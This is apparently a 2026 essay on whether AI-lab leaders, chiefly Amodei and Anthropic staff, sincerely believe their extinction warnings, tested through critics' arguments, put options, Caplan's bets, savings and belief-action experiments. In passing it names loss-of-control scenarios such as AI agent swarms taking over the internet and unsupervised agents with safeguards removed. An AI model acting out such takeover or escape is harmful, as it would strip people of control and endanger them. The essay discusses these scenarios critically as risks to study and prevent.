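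Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland expects more from this. He estimates that if the company kept it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly accelerating its own development, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

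The training delay is evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously only if the company loses something by it, and the two estimates suggest very different losses. A company that privately thought the danger was nonsense would be unlikely to give up six weeks of a three-month lead, which is half of it. If Anthropic's research slips by only two or three days, it has given up much less. The real loss is probably somewhere in between, because customers pay for finished models and some may leave if a rival's arrives first.

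The announcement also came after Anthropic had sold its shares, so it can't have lowered the price that the first public investors paid. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety, which may be a bigger sacrifice.

### The warning as an advertisement

Critics called such warnings a sales technique long before Anthropic became the main target. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote about OpenAI that frightening customers is no problem "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". The article compares this with the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that supposedly used Facebook data to swing elections. The writer Joseph Bernstein thought this alarm helped Facebook, since advertisers would be delighted to hear that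 their ads were so persuasive. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar charge against Anthropic, which regularly warns of danger and takes in tens of billions of dollars.

Richard Seymour makes the most careful version of this charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour argues that investors will think a machine that could end the human race is worth an enormous share of society's resources, and that fear of it will distract the public from the damage AI is already doing. He also writes that "the risk is the justification" for the companies' existence, because conscientious people must build the machine before evil ones do.

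Seymour accepts that the people who issue these warnings, including Coxon and Hubinger, believe what they say. His argument is about how the warnings help the industry, which they could do even if no one planned it.

Amodei's warnings may well have helped Anthropic. He writes that many recruits join because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He calls the result a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the practices to compete for staff. By his own account, then, a reputation for worrying about safety attracts talented people, who are worth a great deal to an AI company. But this doesn't count much against his sincerity, because people can benefit from warnings they sincerely believe.

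It would also be odd for a company to warn of extinction only to look powerful, since it could tell customers that its model writes excellent software without saying that the model might kill them. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion while saying he isn't worried.

### Rules that only giants can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that protect established companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his objection to the November proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses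 are adopting.

Suppose that complying with the rules costs any company $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. The large company might gain more from losing such competitors than it spends on compliance. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly, a market that a few companies control, unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

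This argument works only if the rules apply to small companies. Amodei's proposals are for frontier AI, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law, SB 53, that puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Most such rules would exempt start-ups that build on other companies' models but cover a new company that wanted to train a frontier model, which would need billions of dollars for computers anyway. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, since anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards. A law that covered those models would fit Sacks's description better.

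Karpf makes a stronger case that the proposals serve Anthropic. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic was winning the AI race when he called for it to slow down. If all the leading companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei himself says one benefit of coordination is that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

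Karpf also doubts that Amodei's proposed inspectors would be independent. They would have desks at the AI companies and examine the same models as the staff, perhaps for a fifth of the pay, so many would end up applying for jobs there. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose huge fines. By November Amodei was also asking for a law, which answers part of this objection.

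A self-serving rule can still be a good one, and a person can sincerely favor it. Passengers and airlines with good safety records both benefit when regulators ground careless airlines. Amodei's support for a rule that burdens Anthropic more than its rivals would be evidence that he cares about more than the company's position. The 14-day wait is a small example as long as only Anthropic observes it.

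In September, Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). It seems unlikely that Anthropic did so, because the departing employee accused the company of gambling with everyone's lives weeks before it hoped to sell its shares.

### If they believed it, they would stop

Two days earlier, Sacks had asked the better question of why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport had already compared the companies to a carmaker in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but saying it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist.

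After Hubinger's statement, Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, tried to work out what the companies would have to stop. He thinks nearly all of the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, agents that run for days unsupervised with hacking tools and their safeguards removed. He distinguishes these from ordinary coding assistants, citing OpenAI's finding of no serious incidents in tens of millions of records of the assistants' work. He concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI could give up the dangerous agents today with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

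If that is right, the companies would lose little by stopping, so B in the decision rule would be close to zero, and a company that put even a small probability on catastrophe should stop. Newport guesses, however, that the companies' leaders hold something like a religious faith in superintelligence, which they expect to either heal or destroy the world. He doesn't conclude that the companies are bluffing.

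He probably underestimates the cost. Customers want agents that can work for long periods without help, and the research that improves coding assistants also improves dangerous agents. Companies also remove safeguards in some tests to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. But a company could stop some of this work, such as letting agents improve their own code, and still sell chatbots.

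Amodei gives two reasons for continuing to build AI despite his warnings. First, if Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals and authoritarian states would carry on. He also expects enormous benefits, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Someone with those experiences could sincerely both fear AI and want it soon.

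Neither answer explains why the company couldn't slow down a little without waiting for a law. When it delayed training in November, it proved Sacks right that it could. The delay also showed that Amodei was willing to do some of what he was asking for before anyone made him.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Alexander called all the theories about marketing and regulatory capture clearly false. He argued that experts without ties to the companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

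His evidence about outside experts includes AI Impacts' 2024 survey and warnings from Hinton, Bengio and former employees such as Kokotajlo and Coxon. He slightly overstates how independent this group is, since Hinton worked at Google for ten years. Still, many people with no product to sell give the same warning as Amodei, which rules out the idea that marketing departments invented the fear. Their agreement is only indirect evidence about what Amodei believes, because a person can profit from repeating a true warning without believing it.

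Amodei's early statements are more direct evidence. In 2013 he had no AI product to promote. Suppose half of the founders who truly feared AI would have left some record of that fear before entering the industry, compared with one in fifty of those who later pretended to fear it. Such a record would then be 25 times as likely if he was sincere. An observer who initially gave him a 20 percent chance of being sincere should raise it to 86 percent.

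But that is evidence of what he believed in 2013. Since then, his fear could have become a habit of speech, a company slogan or a half-belief that no longer affects his plans. His conduct has changed much more than his words. In 2017 he wanted companies to cooperate to prevent an arms race, and by 2026 he was leading one of the main competitors. He would reply that he founded Anthropic to make the competition safer. A less generous explanation is that he wanted to win and found a reason that fit his old beliefs, which would be motivated reasoning rather than lying. Outsiders can't tell from a transcript which explanation is right.

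There is now more support for the argument that warning of catastrophe would be a foolish way for Amodei to seek favorable regulation. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI's leaders as a huge political liability. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would destroy Anthropic's main project, and Gary Marcus has called for a boycott. VandeHei and Allen found that by December, Amodei's September essay had led to no new laws.

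But clever people do sometimes attempt foolish plots, and this one may have looked better in 2023, when politicians were eager for AI executives' advice. The warnings haven't visibly hurt Anthropic's business either, since it still went public after its staff had talked openly about extinction. Alexander's argument counts against a deliberate scheme. It doesn't rule out that Amodei is sincere but noticed that his warnings were good for business, and so never had to choose between warning people and helping his company.

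### Why believers don't bomb data centers

Some people thought Coxon and Hubinger could not mean what they said. The argument, as Goedecke summarizes it in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, is that anyone who really believed this would be bombing data centers instead of posting on Twitter. The same argument applies to Amodei and to every researcher who fears AI and lives peacefully.

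The argument assumes that violence would reduce the danger. Goedecke replies that nobody can bomb every data center in the world. Even a long interruption at one company might achieve very little. In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying Anthropic's main training run by six weeks gains two or three days. An attack would also turn the public against everyone who shares the attacker's fears, give companies and armies a reason to continue the work in secret, and wreck the trust that countries need to agree on limits. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone therefore has strong reason to oppose violence. Yudkowsky, who is close to certain, wants governments to enforce an international ban but rejects attacks by individuals.

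The argument also assumes that a believer would consider such violence permissible. Most people think it is wrong to murder or maim innocent people even for a good cause, and believing in a great danger doesn't change that. Many Americans say that abortion is the killing of a child, and almost none of them attack clinics. After 1945 many physicists thought nuclear war likely, and they responded by founding journals and lobbying for arms control, which nobody takes as evidence that they weren't afraid.

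Goedecke adds a reason that applies to Amodei in particular. Many people in AI think that superintelligence could also save humanity, and that whoever builds it first will be able to stop everyone else. Someone who believes this will want to build it before a careless rival does. A person who follows this plan is acting on a fear of catastrophe, though the plan may be a terrible one.

Failing to take lawful action would be stronger evidence about what Amodei believes, since lobbying, publishing and slowing down are all allowed and can make a difference. He has done all three, though he has slowed down only slightly.

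### Belief, truth and justification

People who argue about Amodei often treat three questions as one: whether he believes his warnings, whether they are correct, and whether he is justified in running Anthropic. The table shows how his critics' answers differ.

| Critic | Are the warnings sincere? | Are they correct? | What is wrong with the conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | No, they are a political ploy | No | It seeks rules that hurt small companies |
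| Seymour, in Jacobin | Yes, at least from Coxon and Hubinger | No, extinction is a fantasy | It attracts money and hides present harms |
| Newport | Yes, as a kind of faith | Not about superintelligence, but the agents are dangerous | It builds reckless systems that few people need |
| Karpf | Yes, from Amodei | Partly, since a commercial race makes harm more likely | It puts business first and trusts the industry to police itself |
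| Lifland | Takes Amodei at his word | Yes, and the danger is harder to remove than he thinks | It slows down far too little |

Only Sacks disputes that the warnings are sincere. The others object to what the company does, even though they think Amodei or his staff mean what they say.

Amodei's record, what he says in private and what he has given up are evidence of whether he is sincere, but they don't help to decide whether he is right. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it can't come to want humanity gone. Newport thinks such models are too uneven in their abilities to become superintelligent. If either is correct, Amodei is mistaken even if he is sincere. An insincere warning can also be true. For example, a salesman might sell a family flood insurance while privately laughing at the idea of a flood, and their house might later flood.

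Amodei's justification for running Anthropic depends on how the world would fare without it. He accepts this standard himself, since he helped found the company in the belief that it would make AI less dangerous overall. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the builders' choices change the odds. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. If it would be 27 percent without Anthropic, he is right by his own standard to continue. If it would be 23 percent, the company adds two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone.

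Amodei could be completely sincere in either case, and he admits that the comparison is difficult. A leading company has more influence on its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

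If Amodei believes his own warnings, his work is in one way harder to justify than the fraud some critics accuse him of. An executive who privately thinks AI is safe and exaggerates the danger to sell it is dishonest, but he isn't knowingly risking anyone's life. If Amodei is sincere, he has spent years building something he thinks has up to a one in four chance of going terribly wrong, and he owes the people he puts at risk a much better justification.

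## Put options, pensions and bets: Cowen's test of sincerity

Quitting a job is a sacrifice and, for most researchers, barely changes the risk, so investing seems to be a clearer test of what they believe. Nora could bet a few thousand dollars on disaster without giving up her career or considering who would replace her.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has since at least 2024 urged people who fear AI to test their sincerity by buying put options, which are contracts that pay if share prices fall below a set level. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, an August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he told them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on the options and keep the rest of their savings invested as usual. He thinks that most bad scenarios have "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", at which the options would pay out, well before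 everyone dies. If no disaster comes, the buyers can think of the cost as insurance they turned out not to need. Cowen writes that few if any of the worriers do this, perhaps because "deep down" they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

### When a put option pays

Suppose a fund that tracks the stock market costs $100 a share, and Nora can pay $1 for the right to sell one share for $70 at any time in the next year. With $5,000 she buys 5,000 of these options. If the fund falls to $50, she can buy shares at that price and sell them for $70, so she gets $20 from each option, or $100,000 in total. If it falls only to $75, or if the fall to $50 comes a month after her options expire, she gets nothing.

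Nora can profit from an AI catastrophe only if something alarming happens while people are still alive and makes share prices fall a long way before her options expire. Her broker and the exchange then have to stay in business and pay her. She also needs time to spend the money and something worth buying.

| What happens | Share prices | Do the puts pay? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes companies far more profitable and nothing goes wrong | Rise | No |
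| The same boom ends in sudden extinction | Rise until the end | No |
| People slowly lose control to AI systems that run profitable companies | Probably rise | No |
| An AI attack cripples banks, and worse follows months later | Crash | Yes, if the exchange still works |
| Frightened governments ban frontier AI | AI shares crash, and others may follow | Perhaps |
| AI disappoints its investors | Crash | Yes |

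The last row is a problem for Cowen's test, because someone who thinks AI is overhyped has at least as good a reason to buy puts as someone who fears extinction. If Nora bought them, an observer couldn't tell which view she held.

Whether the puts are worth their price depends on how likely she thinks a crash is. Suppose buyers get back an average of $3,000 of every $5,000 they spend from crashes unrelated to AI, and sellers keep the rest for taking the risk. Hubinger estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe at a little over 10 percent within a decade, or roughly 1 percent a year. If she shares that estimate, the chance of a catastrophe adds at most about $1,000 to her average payout, even if every catastrophe begins with a crash. She would still lose about $1,000 a year on average.

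Christiano's estimate of 15 percent over three years is about 5 percent a year, which would come to $5,000. Someone who shares that estimate should expect to profit if at least 40 percent of such catastrophes would begin with a crash that comes in time. So the test is more demanding for people who expect disaster soon, and even more so for those who expect a visible one. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which is the kind of stage Cowen has in mind.

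Cowen could reply that people buy fire insurance, even though they lose money on average, because they would badly need the money after a fire. Nora works for an AI company and owns its shares, so a crash might cost her both her job and her savings. That gives her a good reason to buy some protection, but she would have the same reason if she thought AI was harmless and feared only a bubble.

### A boom before the disaster

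Cowen quotes the science writer Tom Chivers, who thought the challenge missed the point. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would be "a terrible idea". He also sees a real chance that AI will kill everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar reply a few weeks later in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias 2026). He reports that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic. He bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia on their advice and did well. They also advised him to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares, which he didn't do but which would also have paid off. These people believe that AI will transform the world and that this could lead to extinction, and for an investor the first belief matters more. Yglesias writes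 that in financial terms the opposite of their view is "it's all a bubble".

Cowen's answer to people who point to their Nvidia shares is that such investments are easy bets, since shares tend to earn a normal return even if the buyer's theory is completely wrong. He says people's short positions, which gain when prices fall, reveal their "true soul". He is right that owning Nvidia is no evidence of fearing extinction, because an optimist would own it too. Yglesias himself finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers are so hard to tell apart from the optimists.

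But some people in AI safety make riskier bets than Cowen allows for. Yglesias knows some who recommend buying large amounts of call options, which pay only if the stock market rises a long way and otherwise lose everything. Someone who buys them is staking money on the unusual belief that AI will transform the economy, but not on the belief that it will cause extinction.

Others reply that they don't know when the disaster will come. Cowen's proposal partly answers this objection, since a person can buy new puts every year. If Nora spends $5,000 a year and the crash comes in the ninth year, she will have paid $45,000 for a payout of $100,000. If it comes after the twentieth year, she will have lost money despite being right.

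Cowen also quotes the reply that markets are bad at pricing unusual long-term risks. If so, he says, puts are too cheap and people worried about AI should buy more. This follows only if the market has underpriced the risk of a crash. If it has instead underpriced the risk of a boom followed by sudden extinction, puts are still a bad buy.

In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, a Marginal Revolution post from October 2024, Cowen attacked the idea that an AI catastrophe would come as a surprise. He argued that if share prices won't fall even partly in advance, then no more investors will be persuaded of the danger before it arrives. People who expect no such fall are therefore predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading, which he took as a sign of a weak argument.

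The argument assumes that investors who were persuaded of the danger would sell. Suppose an investor comes to believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction. Selling her shares for cash won't protect her, because extinction would make the cash worthless too. She might want to spend more soon, but she might also expect AI companies to make huge profits first. Fear of AI has spread widely since 2024, and Anthropic still sold its shares to the public.

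### A loan from Bryan Caplan

Nobody can collect a bet after the end of the world, so Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Cowen's, proposed that the optimist pay first and the pessimist pay back more if the world survives. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth".

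Turning $100 into $200 over 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that interest rates would stay below that level.

Whether the bet is good for Yudkowsky depends on his discount rate, which is how much less a payment matters to him for each year it lies in the future. At 2 percent, a debt of $200 due in 13 years is as bad as losing 200 ÷ 1.02¹³, or about $155, today. If p is his probability that AI ends the world before 2030, he has to repay with probability 1 − p, so he gains if

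100 > (1 − p) × 155,

which is true if p is above about 35 percent. The next table shows how much this depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate above inflation | Chance of doom by 2030 above which he gains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% or more | 0% |

Someone in the bottom row should take the bet even if he is sure the world will survive. A person with credit card debt is in that position, since paying off $100 of debt at 20 percent interest saves far more than the bet costs. So someone may accept the money only because he wants cash now.

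In a comment below the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and he wouldn't have to repay either debt if the world ended first. The bank loan would be the better deal however likely he thought doom was, so if he could get one, he must have had some reason to bet other than the money.

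Yudkowsky gave one in the same comments. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky had jokingly imagined exploiting this pattern by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

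Caplan's side of the bet reveals just as little. He calls the fear of AI fanciful, but someone who put the chance of doom at 30 percent and could earn 2 percent elsewhere would still come out ahead on average by taking a bet like this.

Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Because less than four years remained, Colbourn is paying at least 19 percent a year in interest. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the bet is worthwhile to him only if he puts the chance of doom by then above about 46 percent. Most people could borrow at a lower rate, so the bet makes better sense as a public statement than as a way to raise money.

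Caplan added that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is almost certain of doom, but not to Nora. If she borrows $100,000 for ten years at 8 percent above inflation, she will owe about $216,000 at the end. A 10 percent chance of never having to repay it is worth the same to her as a cut in the interest rate from 8 to 6.9 percent, which is too small to justify borrowing heavily. Even someone who put the chance of doom at 90 percent might not want to risk being bankrupt for the rest of her life, and few banks would lend her much without checking that she could repay. If she cares about other people, she might also prefer working to prevent the disaster to enjoying herself until it comes.

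A bet on what will happen before any extinction avoids some of these problems. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change happens in at least one year by the end of 2044. He can collect if he is right and still alive, so his willingness to bet is better evidence of what he expects. But the transformation he expects could go either way, and the bet was not meant to measure how likely he thinks extinction is.

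### Pensions and children

Critics often ask why people who fear AI still pay into a pension. Even if Nora's entire 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe applies to the years before she retires, she still has a 90 percent chance of needing the money, assuming she doesn't die of something else first.

Suppose she divides a fixed sum between her working life and an equally long retirement, and her savings earn no interest. If she were sure of surviving, she would save half. The table shows how much she should save if she is less sure, which depends on her coefficient of risk aversion, as in Jones's model.

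| Chance of extinction before retirement | Share to save, coefficient of 1 | Share to save, coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 70% | 23% | 35% |
| 90% | 9% | 24% |

A drop from 50 to 47 percent would be too small to reveal Nora's fear. Even someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not should save a large part of what she otherwise would, because being poor in old age is bad enough to guard against. If her employer matches her contributions dollar for dollar, she has even more reason to save.

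Expecting AI to transform the economy can also be a reason to save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy in which AI takes over work that people do now, and each household's share of this automated labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households that expect this try to build up wealth first. A researcher who thinks her job will disappear might therefore save heavily for the 90 percent of cases in which she survives, and a large pension would not show that she doubted the 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

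Having children is even harder to interpret. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, and parents who knew this had children anyway. They evidently thought a life that might be short was worth starting, or wanted a family whatever the odds, or had little choice. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within 20 years at 10 percent can expect far better odds for her child than those parents could. Having a child is much harder to reconcile with an estimate of 80 percent, but a parent who believes this might still think ten happy years are better than none. Someone who decides against having a child may do so for reasons unrelated to AI.

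Some financial decisions would be more revealing. If a researcher says that extinction is 90 percent likely within five years, but locks most of her pay into an account that she can't touch for 30 years, with no employer contribution or tax saving to justify it, she is acting as if survival were almost certain. It would be reasonable to suspect that she only half believes her forecast, although she may have filled in the form years ago and forgotten about it.

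### What interest rates say about everyone else

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied the same reasoning to whole economies in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argue that expecting powerful AI soon should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether people think it will go well or badly. People who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that the effect should reach even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US government bonds.

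In an earlier version of the argument, posted on a web forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would.

A standard formula shows how much expecting extinction or faster growth should change the real interest rate. The rate is roughly people's impatience, plus expected growth times the coefficient of risk aversion, plus the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and a coefficient of 1, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone believed there was a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, the rate would rise by about 1 percentage point. If they thought the same 10 percent was spread from now to 2100, it would rise by only 0.14 points, too little to notice. But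 if they expected AI to raise growth to 10 percent a year, it would rise by 8 points.

Low rates are therefore much better evidence that investors don't expect an AI boom than that they put the chance of extinction below 10 percent. High rates would also be ambiguous, because in Maresca's model households race to get rich before AI arrives, which alone pushes rates to between 10 and 16 percent without anyone fearing extinction.

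Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, has also questioned the link. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth that gives people more of what they already buy makes saving less attractive, but growth that brings new products may not. For example, if people expected AI to invent a treatment that added 20 years to their lives, many would save to afford it, which would push interest rates down.

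A market rate reflects the beliefs of everyone who borrows and lends, so it might show that Nora disagrees with most investors, but not that she secretly agrees with them. If she thinks they are wrong, she could take out a long fixed-rate mortgage. She would gain if interest rates rose, and she would never finish repaying it if the world ended, but millions of homeowners already have such mortgages for reasons unrelated to AI.

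### How much people act on what they sincerely believe

Cowen's test, like the complaint about careers, assumes that people act on their sincere beliefs. Economists have checked this assumption in settings where people have little reason to lie.

In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) surveyed customers of the investment company Vanguard every two months and compared their answers with their investments. They collected 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020. The respondents had an average of $520,000 at Vanguard, so they had good reason to invest according to their beliefs.

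For each extra percentage point that people expected shares to return over the next year, they kept only about 0.7 percentage points more of their money in shares. In a standard model, a rational investor with moderate risk aversion would keep 4 to 6 points more. At the upper end of that range, someone who expected a 10 percent return would hold about 31 points more in shares than someone who expected 5 percent, but the difference was typically about 3.5 points.

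Some of this gap comes from careless answers, because a person who types a slightly wrong number seems not to act on her belief. Giglio and colleagues corrected for such errors with a second question about the same belief, which raised the figure from 0.7 to about 1.2, still far below the model's prediction. Taxes on selling shares, inattention and lack of confidence explained much of the rest. The figure was about 3.6, an imprecise estimate, among customers who traded often, logged in at least seven times a month, were extremely confident in their forecasts and paid no tax on their trades.

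The average respondent also saw a 5.3 percent chance that the stock market would fall by more than 30 percent within a year, but kept about two-thirds of her money in shares. This doesn't mean she was lying about the risk. She presumably thought the likely gains justified it, or hadn't got round to changing her investments.

Laboratory experiments remove most of these obstacles. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-player games in which each player chose one of three actions and the payoffs depended on both choices. The players also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. In almost half of the games, they did not choose the action that would earn them the most on average according to the probabilities they had stated. Their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions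 did, as if they had treated the two tasks as different games.

Other experiments have found somewhat more consistency. Rey-Biel (2009) found that 67 percent of actions in ten similar games were the best response to the player's stated beliefs (*Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*). Wolff and Folli list seven earlier studies whose main figures range from 52 to 89 percent, with the highest in games that had only two options. Making people think harder doesn't seem to solve the problem. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) led players through their values and beliefs step by step before they chose, but only just over half of the choices fitted what the players had said (*Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*).

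One explanation is that people don't have a single probability in mind. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, give the example of someone who bets a colleague that his football team will win the final. During the conversation he thinks the odds are 60 to 40 in his favor. On the way home he remembers that a top scorer is injured and puts his chances at about one in three. He has learned nothing new, but each time he considers the question he picks a different number from a range he finds plausible.

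To test this, Wolff and Folli had 55 people choose one of four boxes in each of 24 rounds. They could win 7 euros by picking a different box from the one a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen. After each choice, they stated how likely that person was to have chosen each box. Only about 68 percent of choices fitted the stated probabilities, compared with the 25 percent that random clicking would produce. In a follow-up, the experimenters asked for the probabilities again after a seven-second pause, and people often gave different ones. The less certain people were of their beliefs, the less consistently they acted on them.

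Nora's 10 percent may be a number of this kind. If her sense of the risk varies between 1 and 30 percent, she might think of 10 when she answers a survey and 2 when a recruiter calls with a generous offer. She would be sincere both times, but her career still wouldn't fit her survey answer. This wouldn't be akrasia either, because she isn't acting against her judgment when she accepts the offer. But if she thinks of low numbers mainly when there is money to be made, she is probably engaging in motivated reasoning.

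These results make it harder to infer insincerity from conduct, because honest people often don't act on a belief they have just stated, even when they could earn money by doing so. But a career lasts much longer than a laboratory game, so a researcher has years to notice that her work doesn't match her stated fears. Inattention is also a weaker excuse for someone who thinks about AI every day. She is more like the confident Vanguard customers who logged in very often, whose beliefs influenced their investments several times as much as the average customer's did.

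The Vanguard study also found that changes in customers' beliefs barely predicted when they would trade, but when they did trade, their beliefs helped predict whether they bought or sold shares, and how much. Many researchers may likewise stay in a job out of habit, whatever they think about AI. Their beliefs are more likely to show when they have to choose anyway, such as when they graduate, when their team closes or when two companies make them an offer. If Nora has to pick between two similar jobs several times and always takes the more dangerous one, that is better evidence that the 10 percent doesn't matter much to her than staying in the same job for ten years would be.
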